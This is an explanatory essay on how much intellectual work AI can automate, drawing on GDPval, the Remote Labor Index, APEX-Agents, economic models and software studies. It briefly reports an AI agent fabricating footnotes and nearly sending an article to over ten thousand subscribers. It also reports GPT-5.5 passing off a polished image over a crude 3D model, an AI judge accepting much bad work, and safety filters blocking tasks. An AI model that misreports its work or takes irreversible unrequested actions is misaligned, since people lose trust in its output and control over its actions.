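An average score is a poor guide to reliability. IBTimes UK also gives OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A system that is right more than nine times in ten may therefore get over a third of the questions wrong at least once in five tries. An analyst would also need to know which questions those were before they could stop checking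 its answers.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on a wide range of paid office work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote from a customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

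The share of tasks on which AI wins or ties has risen fast. When the test launched, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%, according to CoinGeek. The record was 74% in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model, which seems to be the highest published share. OpenAI now uses a second version with longer assignments, but the published results give only the gains from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models against one another on its own adaptation of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, after taking roughly half as many steps per task. Such a ranking can't show how much work is left, because it doesn't compare the models with professionals.

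A win shows only that an expert preferred the AI's version to the professional's. The professional's version may have been mediocre, or both may have needed repairs. When the AI's version lost, it might still have been good enough for a client. The 84.9% therefore doesn't show that 15% of this work remains. Experts also often disagree about which version is better. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, citing critics of GDPval, puts their agreement on one set of tasks at 71%.

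Some of the tasks have become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One, for example, calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from finished work instead of new tasks. They paid freelancers on the site Upwork an average of $41 each for samples of past jobs, and added some work from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, the files the job requires and the work the professional delivered. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, another for an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. The projects took the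 professionals 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

An AI system gets the brief and the files, cannot ask the client questions, and hands in its work. Three raters compare this work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects they accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

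In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Weighted by project cost, its rate was 1.2%. The failures included an eight-second video where the brief had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

The raters agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two raters who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers rechecked every piece of work that the raters had accepted, which can catch bad work that got through but not good work that the raters wrongly rejected.

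By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best rate to about 16%, though sources differ on the exact figure. Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% on 6 July, as did The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which explains that raters could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That rate fits 35 acceptances out of 218, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, as does the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, in a copy from 23 July. This lower rate fits 38 acceptances out of 240, so the raters probably judged the missing projects later and accepted three of them.

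The difference hardly matters, because 240 projects are a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error is nearly five percentage points. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra seem to have no published scores.

Better tools may explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI system that reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first system revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. New models and new tools arrived together, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with much the same set-up as Fable 5 and a smaller budget, so the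 choice of model matters.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's tasks, while raters on the Remote Labor Index accepted 6% of its work. If the rest counts as work left to automate, the remaining share is 15% on GDPval and 94% on the Remote Labor Index.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index leans towards video, 3D models and graphic design. This is partly because raters must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser, which is why Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming. They argue that their selection is still closer to the freelance market, where software, research and writing make up a much smaller share of the work than in earlier tests.

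GDPval tasks usually require text, spreadsheets or slides, which AI can produce by writing code. A project on the index may instead require a 3D model that the client can open and edit. AI systems are still poor at operating 3D modeling software and checking the result by eye. Photoshop and some other standard programs also don't run on Linux, the operating system used in the test, so AI has to work with weaker substitutes.

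The time a task takes a person is not a reliable guide to whether AI can do it. Projects on the index take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but within the index, AI did no worse on long projects than on short ones. It failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours.

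The level of detail in the instructions probably isn't the main reason either, because both tests supply all the facts the job requires. They differ in how much of the standard for judging the work anyone can write down. A price quote is right if it uses the right prices and follows the stated rules, but a brief for a logo can't spell out what would make the logo look professional.

The judging rules differ as well. A poor report can win on GDPval if the professional's report was worse, whereas the index also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work. Nobody seems to have judged the output from one test by the other's rule, so we don't know how much the difference matters.

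Both figures are values of f, the share of the tested work that AI fails, not estimates of how much intellectual work remains, and coverage is low. The projects on the index come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If every category held the same amount of work, and the sampled projects were typical of their categories, the index would cover 36% of the work on Upwork, and Fable 5's result would put the share left to automate between 30% and 94%. The index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team.

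### Finding the facts first

APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, gives AI systems something closer to the context a worker has. It contains 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours each. In one, the system must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it. It has to find the facts in folders that also contain files about another client and the privacy laws of other countries. A language model then checks the answer against a list of facts.

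In February 2026 the best system passed 30% of these tasks. The people who wrote the tasks had used language models to help make them harder, so the result doesn't show that 70% of a junior banker's work was left to automate.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test AI in eleven fields where they expect it to earn the most, from chip design to law. At the launch on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. Under30CEO describes one finance assignment in which a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

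Brand and Burnham argue that even top scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would not show full automation, because the tasks are too self-contained. In all three tests, someone has already worked out what the client wants, and AI produces one result from one fixed request. They expect AI that scores highly to change other jobs as coding tools have changed programming, where people now spend less of their time writing code and more of it planning, delegating and checking.

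The argument is weaker for freelancers, who often do start from a brief and a folder of files, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge. It matters much more for an employee like the policy analyst. Suppose AI produces acceptable work on all eight tasks it passed, each of which used to take her 3.2 hours, but she spends 30 minutes per task collecting files and writing instructions, then 18 minutes checking the result. She still spends 48 minutes on each task, a quarter of the original time. The share of work left to her then depends on what her employer counts as done.

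| What counts as done | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output is acceptable, whatever help it had | 16% | 36% |
| Only the time AI saves her | 32% | 52% |
| AI does the task with no human work | 80% | 100% |

The AI is equally good in all three rows. A test that supplies the files and the instructions measures the first.

### One researcher's own work

In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tested AI on three pieces of his own work, including making a copy of an interactive website. He judged the AI by whether he would use what it produced.

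He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data from an article he had already published and asked it to write an article based on them. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to discuss, and offered explanations without evidence. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The draft improved, but it still had so many small errors that he would rather have written the article again from scratch.

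The other task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter service and to Epoch AI's website, which takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A system that publishes the wrong footnotes once in twenty attempts might score 95% on a test, but he would still have to watch it every time.

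AI did none of the three tasks well enough for him to use the results, at a time when the best GDPval score was above 70%. He gave AI a 10% chance of managing the publishing task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. For the article, he gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

This is thin evidence about AI in general. One person chose the tasks and judged the results, knowing that AI had produced them. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and thought he could have got better results with more effort. Developers have also released several generations of models since. But he knew what each piece of work was for, which a rater who spends twenty minutes judging work from someone else's brief may not. He suggests that people in other fields try AI on three tasks they do regularly, preferably ones that take up much of their time. If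 enough of them also recorded the hours those tasks take, their results would give an estimate of f weighted by working time, which none of these benchmarks reports.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass is a task that testers record as done although AI cannot do it to the stated standard. A false failure is a task they record as not done although AI could do it with a better set-up, or a fairer judge would have passed it. False passes make the upper bound on the remaining work too low, and false failures make the lower bound too high.

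The tasks that AI passed fill 64% of the policy analyst's week. If testers wrongly passed 10% of that work, her upper bound rises from 36% to about 42%. If a quarter of the listed work that AI failed was failed only because of poor prompting or tools, her lower bound falls from 16% to 12%. An employer who knows only that the errors could be this large can only place the share of her work left to automate between 12% and about 42%.

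In symbols, let a be the largest share of the passed work that could be false passes, and b the largest share of the failed work that could be false failures. Then

cf(1 − b) ≤ R ≤ 1 − c(1 − f)(1 − a).

If the checks are perfect, a and b are both zero and this becomes the earlier formula. Otherwise, even a complete list leaves a range of possible values. For the analyst, that range would still run from 15% to 28% if the list covered all of the work and the error rates stayed the same.

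The Center for AI Safety found that false passes can be common when it tried to replace its human raters with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models' work until the judge accepted about 3%, as the human raters had. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human raters accepted 6.25%. If the human raters were right, at least 65% of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why an automated judge has trouble. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI systems do poorly.

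The same judge would distort the analyst's figures less. It accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 projects that people rejected. If it accepted the same share of bad work on her tasks and passed 80% of the listed work overall, only about 3.5% of the passed work would be false passes, because there would be much less bad work to accept. Her upper bound would then be about 38%. An error rate measured on a hard test therefore can't simply be applied to an easy one.

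False failures are harder to count, because proving one requires finding a set-up that works. When Mazeika and colleagues first ran their test, 17.6% of what AI handed in had technical faults such as corrupt files or unusable formats, and better tools might have prevented some of these. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop, a difference of only two projects. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates what models can do. The test gives models 79 tools, many of which repackage ordinary programming tools that the models could probably use better directly.

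Safety filters can cause failures too. According to Under30CEO, they lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. If a model could have done the work without its filter, its failure understates what AI is able to do. But a customer whose request the filter blocks still needs a person to do the job.

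## Whether doing every task amounts to doing the job

Even if AI passed all ten tasks on the policy analyst's list and the testers made no mistakes, it might still be unable to do the part of her job that the list covers. Small errors in separate tasks can add up to a large error in the finished work. Someone also has to choose the tasks, put them in order and combine the results. One slow or poor part can delay or weaken the whole.

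### Errors that multiply

If a piece of work has n steps that succeed or fail independently, each with probability p of success, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. An AI that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time would get all twenty right only 36% of the time, even though a tester who counts 95% as a pass would pass it on every step. At 99% per step, it would get all twenty right 82% of the time. To get all twenty right 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.7% of the time.

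Steps in real work rarely fail independently, so the share of error-free results can be higher or lower than it would be if they did. Suppose AI prepares many briefings, each with twenty steps, and fails each step in 5% of the briefings. If the failures all occur in the same briefings, 95% of the briefings are free of errors. If each step fails in a different 5%, every briefing contains an error. Testing the steps separately can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to test whole briefings.

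The usual reply is that a worker can catch an error and try again. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors in each step, never rejects good work, and sends the step back until it passes. Of every 1,000 first attempts, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, but only 5 of the wrong ones get through, so 99.5% of accepted work is right. Twenty such steps all succeed 90% of the time, compared with 36% without the checker. A checker that catches only half of the errors raises the success rate from 36% to 59%.

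The reply is strongest in programming, where a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Opus 4.7 could hardly have finished a MirrorCode task that takes a person weeks if it had been unable to recover from any of its mistakes. The reply is weaker when the error is a misunderstanding. If AI has misread what the minister wants, a second attempt will probably repeat the misreading, and a checker that reads the request the same way will approve it. Some errors also can't be undone, such as a mistake in an e-mail already sent to ten thousand subscribers. And if the checker is a person, her time counts toward the share of work left to automate.

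Developers could instead make each step more reliable, but this gets expensive. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to buy. Near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more than good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to buy a less accurate system and have people do the rest of the work. They applied the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. They found that a single firm would save money by automating work that makes up about 11% of the labour cost of these tasks, and that most of the saving would come from partial automation.

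That 11% measures how much automation is worth buying, not how much AI can do. It rises sharply when one supplier spreads the development cost over every firm with the same task, as companies that sell language models do. Li and colleagues expect language models to have similar cost curves, but their estimates cover only computer vision.

### The work between the tasks

A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A list maker could respond by adding "decide which hypothesis to test" to the list, and the objection would then be about whether the list is complete.

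The item is easier to add to the list than to test, because the right choice usually depends on what the other tasks have just turned up. If the analyst finds that two figures in a draft disagree, she might ring the statistics office, cut the paragraph or warn the minister, depending on how close the deadline is and who supplied the figures. A test of "check the figures in a draft" ends when AI reports the disagreement, so it doesn't cover the choice of what to do next.

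Hand-overs between people and AI also take time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand, do it with AI's help, or leave it to AI as part of an unbroken run called a chain. In this model, giving each step to the person or AI, whichever is relatively better at it, can be a mistake.

Suppose a briefing has three steps: collecting figures, choosing which to use, and drafting. AI is good at collecting and drafting, but an analyst is better than AI at choosing. If she does the choosing, she spends 20 minutes reading the figures, 5 minutes choosing and 15 minutes telling AI what to draft. If AI does all three steps, she spends 20 minutes checking the result. Letting AI do the step it is worse at halves her time, provided she can spot a bad choice in the finished draft.

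A count of the tasks AI fails at can overstate the work left for people as well as understate it. Where those tasks fall in the sequence also matters. Eight consecutive tasks that AI can do require only one hand-over between people and AI at each end, while eight scattered among tasks it can't do require many more. A small improvement at one step can therefore save a lot of time if it joins two runs of tasks AI can already do.

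The tasks in a job also depend on how an employer has divided the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital might add supervision of the AI to her job, or it might give the supervision to a specialist and leave her with the advising. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that firms may reorganize jobs even if AI takes over no tasks, simply because it reduces the context lost when work passes between people.

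Even within a single task, some cases may take more work than others. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which is about automating governance reviews, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose the analyst's office gets 100 requests for documents. Ninety are routine and take ten minutes each, and ten involve a legal dispute and take ninety minutes each. AI that handles every routine request has done 90% of the cases but only half of the work.

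### When qualities multiply

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it, in which a product needs many steps and one bad step can ruin the whole. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker whose job has n tasks. Output is the product of their qualities:

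Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If AI did all ten of the policy analyst's tasks at 90% of her quality, the result would be worth 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of what she produces. A tester who counted 90% as a pass would still have passed the AI on all ten tasks.

The same multiplication can make partial automation very valuable. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the steps. The worker has h hours, and the quality of a task is the time she spends on it multiplied by her productivity, a. Dividing her time evenly gives each task h/n hours, so

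Y = (ah/n)ⁿ.

If AI takes over k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ, she divides the same hours among the n − k that are left, and output becomes

Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A worker with two tasks and a 40-hour week starts by spending 20 hours on each. If AI takes over one at her old quality, she can spend all 40 hours on the other, which doubles its quality and her output. Even if AI does its task at only 60% of her old quality, output still rises by 20%, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

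Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and conclude that when the quality of one task affects the value of the others, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. The mechanism also makes "the share that remains" ambiguous. If AI takes over eight of ten equal tasks, people still do 20% of the old work, but that 20% may now fill the analyst's whole week. Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans reads this remark in the same way, but adds that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it.

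The formula probably exaggerates the benefit. If eight of ten tasks are automated at the analyst's old quality, the analyst can spend five times as many hours on each of the other two, and the formula gives a 25-fold rise in output. But spending five times as long on a recommendation to a committee doesn't make it five times better. The formula also multiplies the results of the tasks together, and many tasks don't combine that way. For example, a poor summary of one bill doesn't make a good summary of another less useful.

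Employers may automate the last few tasks in a job faster than the earlier ones. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer still has to pay her after automating this one, but if it is her last task, the employer saves her whole wage. A list of the tasks AI cannot do might therefore shrink steadily for years with little effect on employment, and then the job might disappear suddenly.

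### How much faster the whole can get

Suppose a share R of the time still needs people and AI does the rest instantly. Work that used to take one hour now takes R hours, so the speed-up is at most

1/R.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it is split across many processors. For the policy analyst, whose remaining share is between 16% and 36%, the limit on the speedup is between 6.3 and 2.8 times. If she still has to spend 48 minutes collecting files and checking results for each task AI does for her, the limit falls to between 3.1 and 1.9 times.

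The limit applies only if the mix of work stays the same. An office with unlimited free summaries might commission more of them and hold fewer negotiations. How much it would gain depends on how well one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At σ = 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

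Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is below 1, so that output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows however plentiful the others are. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, with everything else unchanged. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Paid cognitive work is perhaps a third of the economy. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 18% at their preferred value of σ = 0.3, raise it by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

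If costs are proportional to time, 1 − s is the remaining share R, and we can compare the two formulas.

| Share of work left to people | Speed-up limit, 1/R | Output gain in Jones and Tonetti's formula, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 16% | 6.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The last column is lower because its formula leaves people idle once AI takes over their tasks, whereas 1/R assumes that the analyst spends the time she saves on the remaining work. If she does this and σ is still 0.3, the value of her output could rise by a factor of more than 1/R, to 4.3 times its original level at a remaining share of 36%, because plentiful summaries partly make up for scarce negotiations. The multiple therefore depends heavily on assumptions, but for any σ below 1 it stays finite as long as people have some work left to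 do.

There is some historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desk today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person working at it is not 100 million times more productive. However, computers could do only some office tasks, and an AI system that could also do the slow ones would remove the weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks disagreement about these bottlenecks is largely why economists expect much less growth from AI than the people building it do.

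### Writing software and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for weak links because developers leave a record of every stage. They save code changes in small batches called commits, then propose a set of changes in a pull request, which another developer reviews before it joins the main version. Eventually they package the program as a release that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, including AI agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Similarly, developers using simpler tools, which complete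 a line as they type, wrote 228% more lines of code but made only 36% more commits and published only 10% more releases.

A developer who spent 23% of her time writing code could expect a gain of about 30% if writing code took no time, so the numbers are plausible under the 1/R limit. The three economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. They fit a weak-link model to the same decline from commits to releases, so the estimate measures how strong the weak links would have to be to explain it and isn't separate evidence that they exist.

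The decline could have other causes. AI makes it easy to start a program for fun or personal use, and the developer may never have meant to release it. Developers also chose whether to use AI, and the study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves. Still, evidence from app stores suggests that more code has not yet led to much more useful software. Four large marketplaces had more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. We can't tell from the data whether the extra apps were poor or customers were slow to find them.

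*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

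The number of pull requests needing review tripled, partly because the company had grown, but the number of reviewers rose only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

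An employer can therefore sometimes get past a weak link, either by automating it or by lowering the standard. It is hard to tell which happened here. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure misses faults nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company has saved its engineers some time if the old reviews caught little, but it may have problems later if they caught a lot.

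AI code reviews also create new work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether the comments AI had posted were valid. Only 13% to 23%, depending on the use, let AI produce review comments without a person involved.

The company's results also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both kinds of work would appear on a task list as "write a code change."

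### How much of AI research AI does

AI research involves all of these difficulties, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research they have automated. They can't easily use O*NET for this. Epoch AI noted in June 2026 that O*NET's tasks are too coarse to track automation in AI research and development, even in the occupations closest to AI researcher.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development work by how large a part its AI model Claude plays in it. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does the work under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

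People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the 26% counts as partial automation, and the index doesn't show that people have only 74% of the work left to do. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings. If those models overestimate Claude's part, the August figure is too high, though the same bias in both months would not easily explain such a large rise.

Over the same period, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development. The 1/R limit suggests that this is compatible with the index. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time and needed no supervision, handing that work to Claude would let the company work at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double its pace this way, it would have to free half of its researchers' time. Claude's help with the other 74% could add to the speed-up, while supervision would reduce it. Computing power may also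 limit the pace, because an experiment needs the same chips for the same number of hours however quickly someone writes its code.

An AI agent can complete a task successfully and still need human help. OpenAI's figures, reported by Help Net Security in September 2026, show that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so we can't work out from the count alone how many hours of human work remain.

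In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects instead of separate tasks. They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work and had the original authors, who knew the questions best, judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, so they would have earned full marks on a list of the engineering tasks, but the original authors rejected both results.

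Two projects are too few to estimate how often this happens. The original authors may also be unusually hard to satisfy, since they had already decided how they would answer the question. A fairer test would have other researchers judge a larger set of finished projects, some by people and some by AI, without knowing which were which.

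## Whether people keep finding new tasks

AI research is fairly new work. The US Census Bureau added "artificial intelligence specialist" to its index of job titles only in 2000, and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. A list of intellectual work based on the 1990 index would have included neither. If new tasks keep appearing, AI could one day do everything on today's list and still leave work for people.

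### Job titles added since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses the Census Bureau's index of job titles to estimate how much American work is new. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders match each description to one of about 35,000 titles. When several descriptions fit no existing title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. The paper compares successive editions of the index and excludes new titles that only reword old ones. It does not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already there.

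The Census Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title, so the economists assumed that every title within an occupation has the same number of workers. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5% of its workers count as doing new work. By this method, about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. Adding new titles equal to about 1.2% of the existing ones each year would produce the 60% figure over those 78 years.

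That pace may be too high, because a new job title can take years to attract many workers. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same economists, avoids the assumption by using workers' own job descriptions. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers had jobs introduced since 1970 (Stone Center, *What makes new work different from more work?*, 2026). Even over this shorter period, a pace of 1.2% a year would have put the share above 40%. The 18% implies a pace of about 0.4% a year. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from a real slowdown after 1970.

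Both figures count job titles, which are a rough guide to tasks. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, although people had recommended wine in restaurants long before then. A new title often marks new expertise in an old activity, such as an electrician's knowledge of solar panels. But a policy analyst who starts using satellite data to check crop forecasts has a new task under her old title.

New work doesn't necessarily follow automation either. Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and what its workers do. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of beauty workers, while a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically matched the tasks of mail handlers. New job titles tended to appear in occupations whose output inventors were improving, but inventions that took over workers' tasks did not predict new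 titles.

### A race between automation and new tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which machines take over old tasks while firms invent new ones for people. The model orders tasks along a line, from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most. The economy uses only the tasks between N − 1 and N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest, so people's share is N − I. Automation increases I, while new tasks increase N and the oldest tasks, at the low end of the line, drop out of use.

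Suppose the stretch runs from 0 to 1 and machines do everything up to 0.6, which leaves people 40% of the tasks. If machines advance to 0.7, people's share falls to 30%. But if new tasks also shift the stretch to run from 0.1 to 1.1, the share returns to 40%, and a quarter of what people do is new.

Wages can keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labour, so firms have less reason to automate the next task and more reason to invent tasks for people. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that this effect may not be strong enough for new tasks to keep pace. If machines are cheap enough compared with wages, all tasks are eventually automated in their model.

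In the model, people are better than machines at every new task. That assumption was reasonable when engineers had to design a machine for each job, but the census can't show whether it is still true. The census records only people's work, so it would miss any new task that machines did from the start. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure new tasks for machines. Their evidence shows that people have kept finding new work, but it doesn't show that machines couldn't have done that work.

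### How much work new tasks would leave

If people keep finding new tasks, the share of tasks AI cannot do may level off above zero. Suppose the number of new tasks each year equals 1% of the existing stock, AI can do none of them at first, and each year it learns to do 20% of the tasks it still cannot do. A new task then stays beyond AI for about five years on average, so the tasks AI cannot do at any time amount to about five years' worth of new ones, or roughly 5% of the total. If AI instead learns 50% of the remaining tasks each year, a new task stays beyond it for about two years and the share settles near 2%.

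In symbols, let g be the yearly arrival rate and a the share of remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. A remaining share of R becomes

((1 − a)R + g)/(1 + g)

a year later. It stops changing when

R = g/(a + g),

which is 4.8% for a takeover rate of 20% and 2.0% for a rate of 50%. With new tasks arriving at 0.4% a year, the pace implied by the direct count of workers, the share would settle near 2% even at the slower takeover rate.

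The table starts from the upper bound of 36% for the policy analyst's job. Its assumptions are that AI automates 20% of the remaining tasks each year and, for simplicity, that every task takes the same amount of time.

| Years from now | No new tasks | 1% new tasks a year, all beyond AI at first | 1% new tasks a year, all within AI's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 14.5% | 11.2% |
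| 10 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

New tasks make little difference in the first five years, because most of what AI cannot do is still on the original list. After twenty years, nearly all of what AI cannot do is new, so someone still using the original list would conclude that almost nothing was left to automate.

A list also becomes less informative as it ages. The analyst's list covers 80% of her working time today. If new tasks add 1% a year to her work and nobody updates the list, it will cover about 72% after ten years. The gap between the lower and upper bounds will have grown from 20 to 28 percentage points, even if every test was correct.

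The result depends on both rates staying constant, and they may not. AI could lead to many new products, which would create more new tasks. If new tasks arrived at 5% a year, the remaining share would settle at 20%. The tasks AI hasn't yet learned may also be the hardest, in which case it would take them over more slowly. If it took them over at 5% a year and new tasks still arrived at the original 1%, the share would settle near 17%.

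The last column of the table shows what happens if AI can do new tasks as soon as they appear. New tasks then lower the remaining share, because they add to the total amount of work but not to the work AI cannot do. If AI could do half of the new tasks immediately, the share would settle at half its former level, or about 2.4%.

AI that follows written instructions is more likely than earlier machines to be able to do a new task as soon as it appears. Suppose a new law requires every ministry to publish a register of its contracts with AI companies. Nobody has done this task before, but it combines familiar steps, and an AI system that can read the law and the contracts might do it on the first day. It could take longer before AI can do a task with no clear precedent, such as settling who is responsible when two departments follow conflicting AI advice. We don't have a count of new tasks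 of each kind.

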